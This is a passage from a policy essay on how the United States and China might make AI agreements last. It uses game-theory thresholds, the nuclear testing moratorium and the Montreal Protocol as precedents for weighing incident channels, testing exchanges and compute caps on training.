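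World trade rules have a clause like this, which lets a country raise tariffs temporarily when a surge of imports hurts an industry. George W. Bush used it to protect American steelmakers in March 2002. The WTO ruled that he hadn't met the conditions, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, more than a year early, and the trading system survived. The rules also make a country wait before protecting the same industry again, for at least as long as the last protection lasted. Bagwell and Staiger (2005) found that limiting repeated use in this way can make governments better off.

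Trump avoided those conditions in 2018 by justifying his steel tariffs under a different exception, for national security, which requires no compensation and has no time limit. A WTO panel ruled against the United States in 2022, but the Biden administration rejected the ruling. The tariffs were still in force in 2025, when Trump doubled them.

Both governments would probably want a national security exception in an AI agreement, but it could exempt the projects that most worry the other side. A safer escape clause would allow the other side extra computing in return. For example, a government could authorize one training run above the ceiling after giving notice, and its rival could then carry out one of the same size. But a model trained during an emergency would still exist after the emergency ended, so escape clauses suit rules on how companies use AI better than limits on training.

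### Matched steps

Governments can also divide a large promise into small steps and stop if the other side does. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 4, cheating 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a cheat 0. Suppose the two sides split the deal into n equal steps, and each notices cheating after one step and then races. A government that meets a cheat now loses 2/n instead of 2. A government that cheats a loyal rival gains from it for only one step, so cheating is worth 2 + 1/n in total. The trust threshold becomes

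p* = 2 / (2n + 1)

| Number of steps | Threshold if a side notices after one step | Threshold if it takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **2** | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| **4** | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| **8** | 0.12 | 0.22 |

If an agreement is carried out in four steps, a government can justify starting even if it puts the chance that the other side will comply as low as 22 percent. This holds only if each side notices a breach soon and the steps are of similar value.

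The best-known success began on September 27, 1991, when George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither leader needed a treaty or a vote, and the two countries removed thousands of weapons from service. But they hadn't agreed to inspections, so outsiders couldn't check American officials' later claim that Russia hadn't finished its cuts.

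In an earlier attempt, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union, which had clearly prepared in advance, resumed on September 1, 1961, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States began small underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to start a large series in the atmosphere.

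### The American halt to nuclear testing

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 23, 1992, although no treaty banning underground tests is in force. The Soviet Union had announced a pause in testing in October 1991, and France stopped testing in April 1992. On June 4, 1992, the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to US tests that would end if any former Soviet republic tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*.

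Some senators objected that many American warheads lacked modern safety features, such as explosives that are very hard to set off by accident, and that engineers needed tests to add them. Senator Mark Hatfield and his allies offered a compromise, printed in the Congressional Record, that stopped all tests until July 1993, allowed up to 15 over the next few years, mainly for safety, and banned underground tests after September 30, 1996. The Senate passed it 68 to 26 on August 3. President Bush disliked the provision but signed it in October, as part of a spending bill that also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

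Under the final law, the American ban on nuclear testing would end if a foreign state tested after September 30, 1996. President Clinton never used the 15 permitted tests, even while China and France were still testing. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the legal ban less than 20 months after it had begun.

The United States did not resume nuclear testing even after the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Each president after Clinton kept the halt as a voluntary policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The country had already carried out 1,054 tests, far more than China's 45, and it had better computer models, so Russia and China would have more to learn if everyone started testing again. The weapons laboratories also had a substitute for testing. Since 1993, the government has paid them to check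 the arsenal with simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. For 2026, the administration requested $4.2 billion for the main research part of that work.

Trump put the halt to nuclear testing in doubt in October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea. He wrote that he had told the Department of War, his name for the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that a different department tests warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify the order. Trump may have meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

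Congress hasn't settled the matter. The day after Trump's order, Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a bill to ban explosive nuclear tests. She said the annual defense law passed in December included parts of her bill. But the law probably doesn't ban the tests, because she was still urging Congress to prohibit them in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2026) the following April.

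In February 2026 the US administration accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, which gave it a possible reason to resume nuclear testing itself. On September 30 the government set off a large explosion under the Nevada desert, using chemical explosives rather than a nuclear device, to learn how to detect other countries' hidden tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that looks after American warheads. Nine days later Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warned in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that an American nuclear test would probably set off a chain of tests by other countries.

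The United States says it would need two to three years to prepare a full nuclear test. On that schedule, a test ordered in October 2025 would take place between October 2027 and October 2028, though a president could waive some of the rules that cause the delay. The delay gives other countries time to object and the next Congress time to refuse to fund the test. A pause on AI training would have no such protection unless companies took the computers apart, because a lab can start a large training run as soon as its data center is free.

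The halt in nuclear testing lasted because it suited the United States, and it would have lasted without the law. An AI pause might last for the same reason if the leading country believed the pause protected its lead. But the country behind would have to accept that lead, as China did when it stopped testing in 1996 after far fewer tests than the United States.

### How chemical companies came to support the Montreal Protocol

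Companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fought limits on them for more than a decade. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont was the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market. It looked for substitutes but cut back that research around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely.

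In September 1986 an American industry alliance announced that it would support international limits, and DuPont soon did the same. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before. An environmental group's lawsuit had also forced the American government to set a timetable for deciding on new rules. American producers therefore faced the prospect of limits at home that their European and Japanese competitors would escape.

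DuPont didn't have CFC substitutes ready to sell for most uses. It thought it could develop them in about five years, but they would cost more, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) argues that the company saw the ban as a business opportunity. Science mattered too, since in March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether, days after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over populated regions.

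The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, a fund to help them pay for it. Members could also tighten existing limits without asking every legislature to ratify a new treaty.

Support for the Montreal Protocol was weaker among industries that had worse substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. American strawberry growers relied on methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that rich countries were supposed to phase out by 2005. The United States obtained exemptions for them and other users for more than a decade. The Chinese foam makers who later used CFC-11 illegally also found the legal alternatives too expensive.

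### Which AI companies would gain from a limit?

AI labs have no clear equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. The closest is earning money from existing models by making them cheaper to run and building them into more products. The table gives rough judgments about a cap on the size of training runs and a milder agreement to test models and report incidents.

| Company | Ceiling on training | Shared testing and incident reports |
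|---|---|---|
| **Leading labs** | Lose their next models but may keep their lead | Small cost |
| **Labs close behind** | Lose a chance to catch up | Heavier cost for their size |
| **Chipmakers** | Fewer orders for training | Little change |
| **Firms that build products on existing models** | Mostly unaffected | Little change |
| **Testing and auditing firms** | More work | More work |

A company with other businesses, such as Google, could give up its next AI model more easily than a lab whose investors are paying for that model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have other large businesses to fall back on, as DuPont did when it gave up CFCs, which made up only 2 percent of its sales.

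Like DuPont, American labs would want any limit at home to bind their foreign competitors too. But most would probably prefer no limit unless the government credibly threatened to impose one.

Chinese labs might accept a high ceiling because they are short of chips and couldn't reach it soon, so it would restrict American labs first. A ceiling low enough to restrict both would cancel part of the American advantage in chips. American companies would therefore have reason to oppose either ceiling.

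### Comparing the current proposals

| Proposal | What each side gives up | What helps it last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Almost nothing | Needs no vote | Depends on labs reporting to their government |
| **Exchange of testing methods** | Some technical knowledge | Useful even if the rival quits | No duty to hold back a model that fails |
| **Human control of military decisions** | Unclear | Neither army wants accidents | Unwritten and hard to check |
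| **MIRI's draft treaty** | Most advanced training | Extensive inspections | Needs strong, lasting support |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the incident channel in September in almost the same words, except that Washington used "SI" for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued that the two governments needed a habit of talking before an emergency. The channel could easily outlast both leaders if both sides kept answering it.

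Bessent added in a November speech that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Better tests help a country even if its rival ignores them. In the earlier model, a government then loses nothing by cooperating alone, so P − S and the trust threshold are both zero. But tests for dangerous abilities can also teach people how to produce those abilities, and each government would probably keep its best tests secret.

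The understanding on military decisions is weaker than the other two because only the American side has announced it. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, said that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommended.

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 is at the other extreme. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Governments would have to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost perhaps half a million dollars. The treaty would also prohibit some research into better training methods, and would last until development could continue safely.

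Such low limits would make a secret project much harder to hide, since a state couldn't disguise it as ordinary commercial work. But they would also create many more opponents, because they would affect universities, hospitals and thousands of companies that have never trained a leading model. The United States would need new laws, and both countries would have to accept inspectors at sensitive sites. The treaty would therefore leave fewer gaps but be less likely to last.

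The two governments could try an intermediate agreement that caps the computing used in any training run slightly above the largest run so far. The cap would last two years, with a joint check every six months, and either side could stop complying if the other did. American labs would give up future growth in training but keep what they already had. Binding those labs would still require an American law, and the cap wouldn't prevent them from getting more out of the same computing.

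### What an easy agreement costs

Negotiators who try to satisfy everyone tend to produce what *Flexibility in International Agreements* calls "lowest common denominator" terms, which suit the most reluctant country. Such an agreement can last for decades because nobody has a reason to break it.

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster over five years is 10 percent. Suppose also that an incident channel would cut that risk by 0.2 percentage points and has a 90 percent chance of lasting, while a strict cap would cut it by 5 points but has only a 20 percent chance of lasting. If an agreement that fails does nothing, the expected benefit is 0.18 points for the channel and 1 point for the cap, more than five times as much.

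The result changes if a failed cap increases the risk, for instance because each side accuses the other of cheating and races harder. If failure adds 1 point, the expected benefit of the cap drops to 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1, or 0.2 points, about the same as the channel's. If failure adds 2 points, the cap does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an ambitious agreement with little support at home is worth trying only if both countries can abandon it without much damage.
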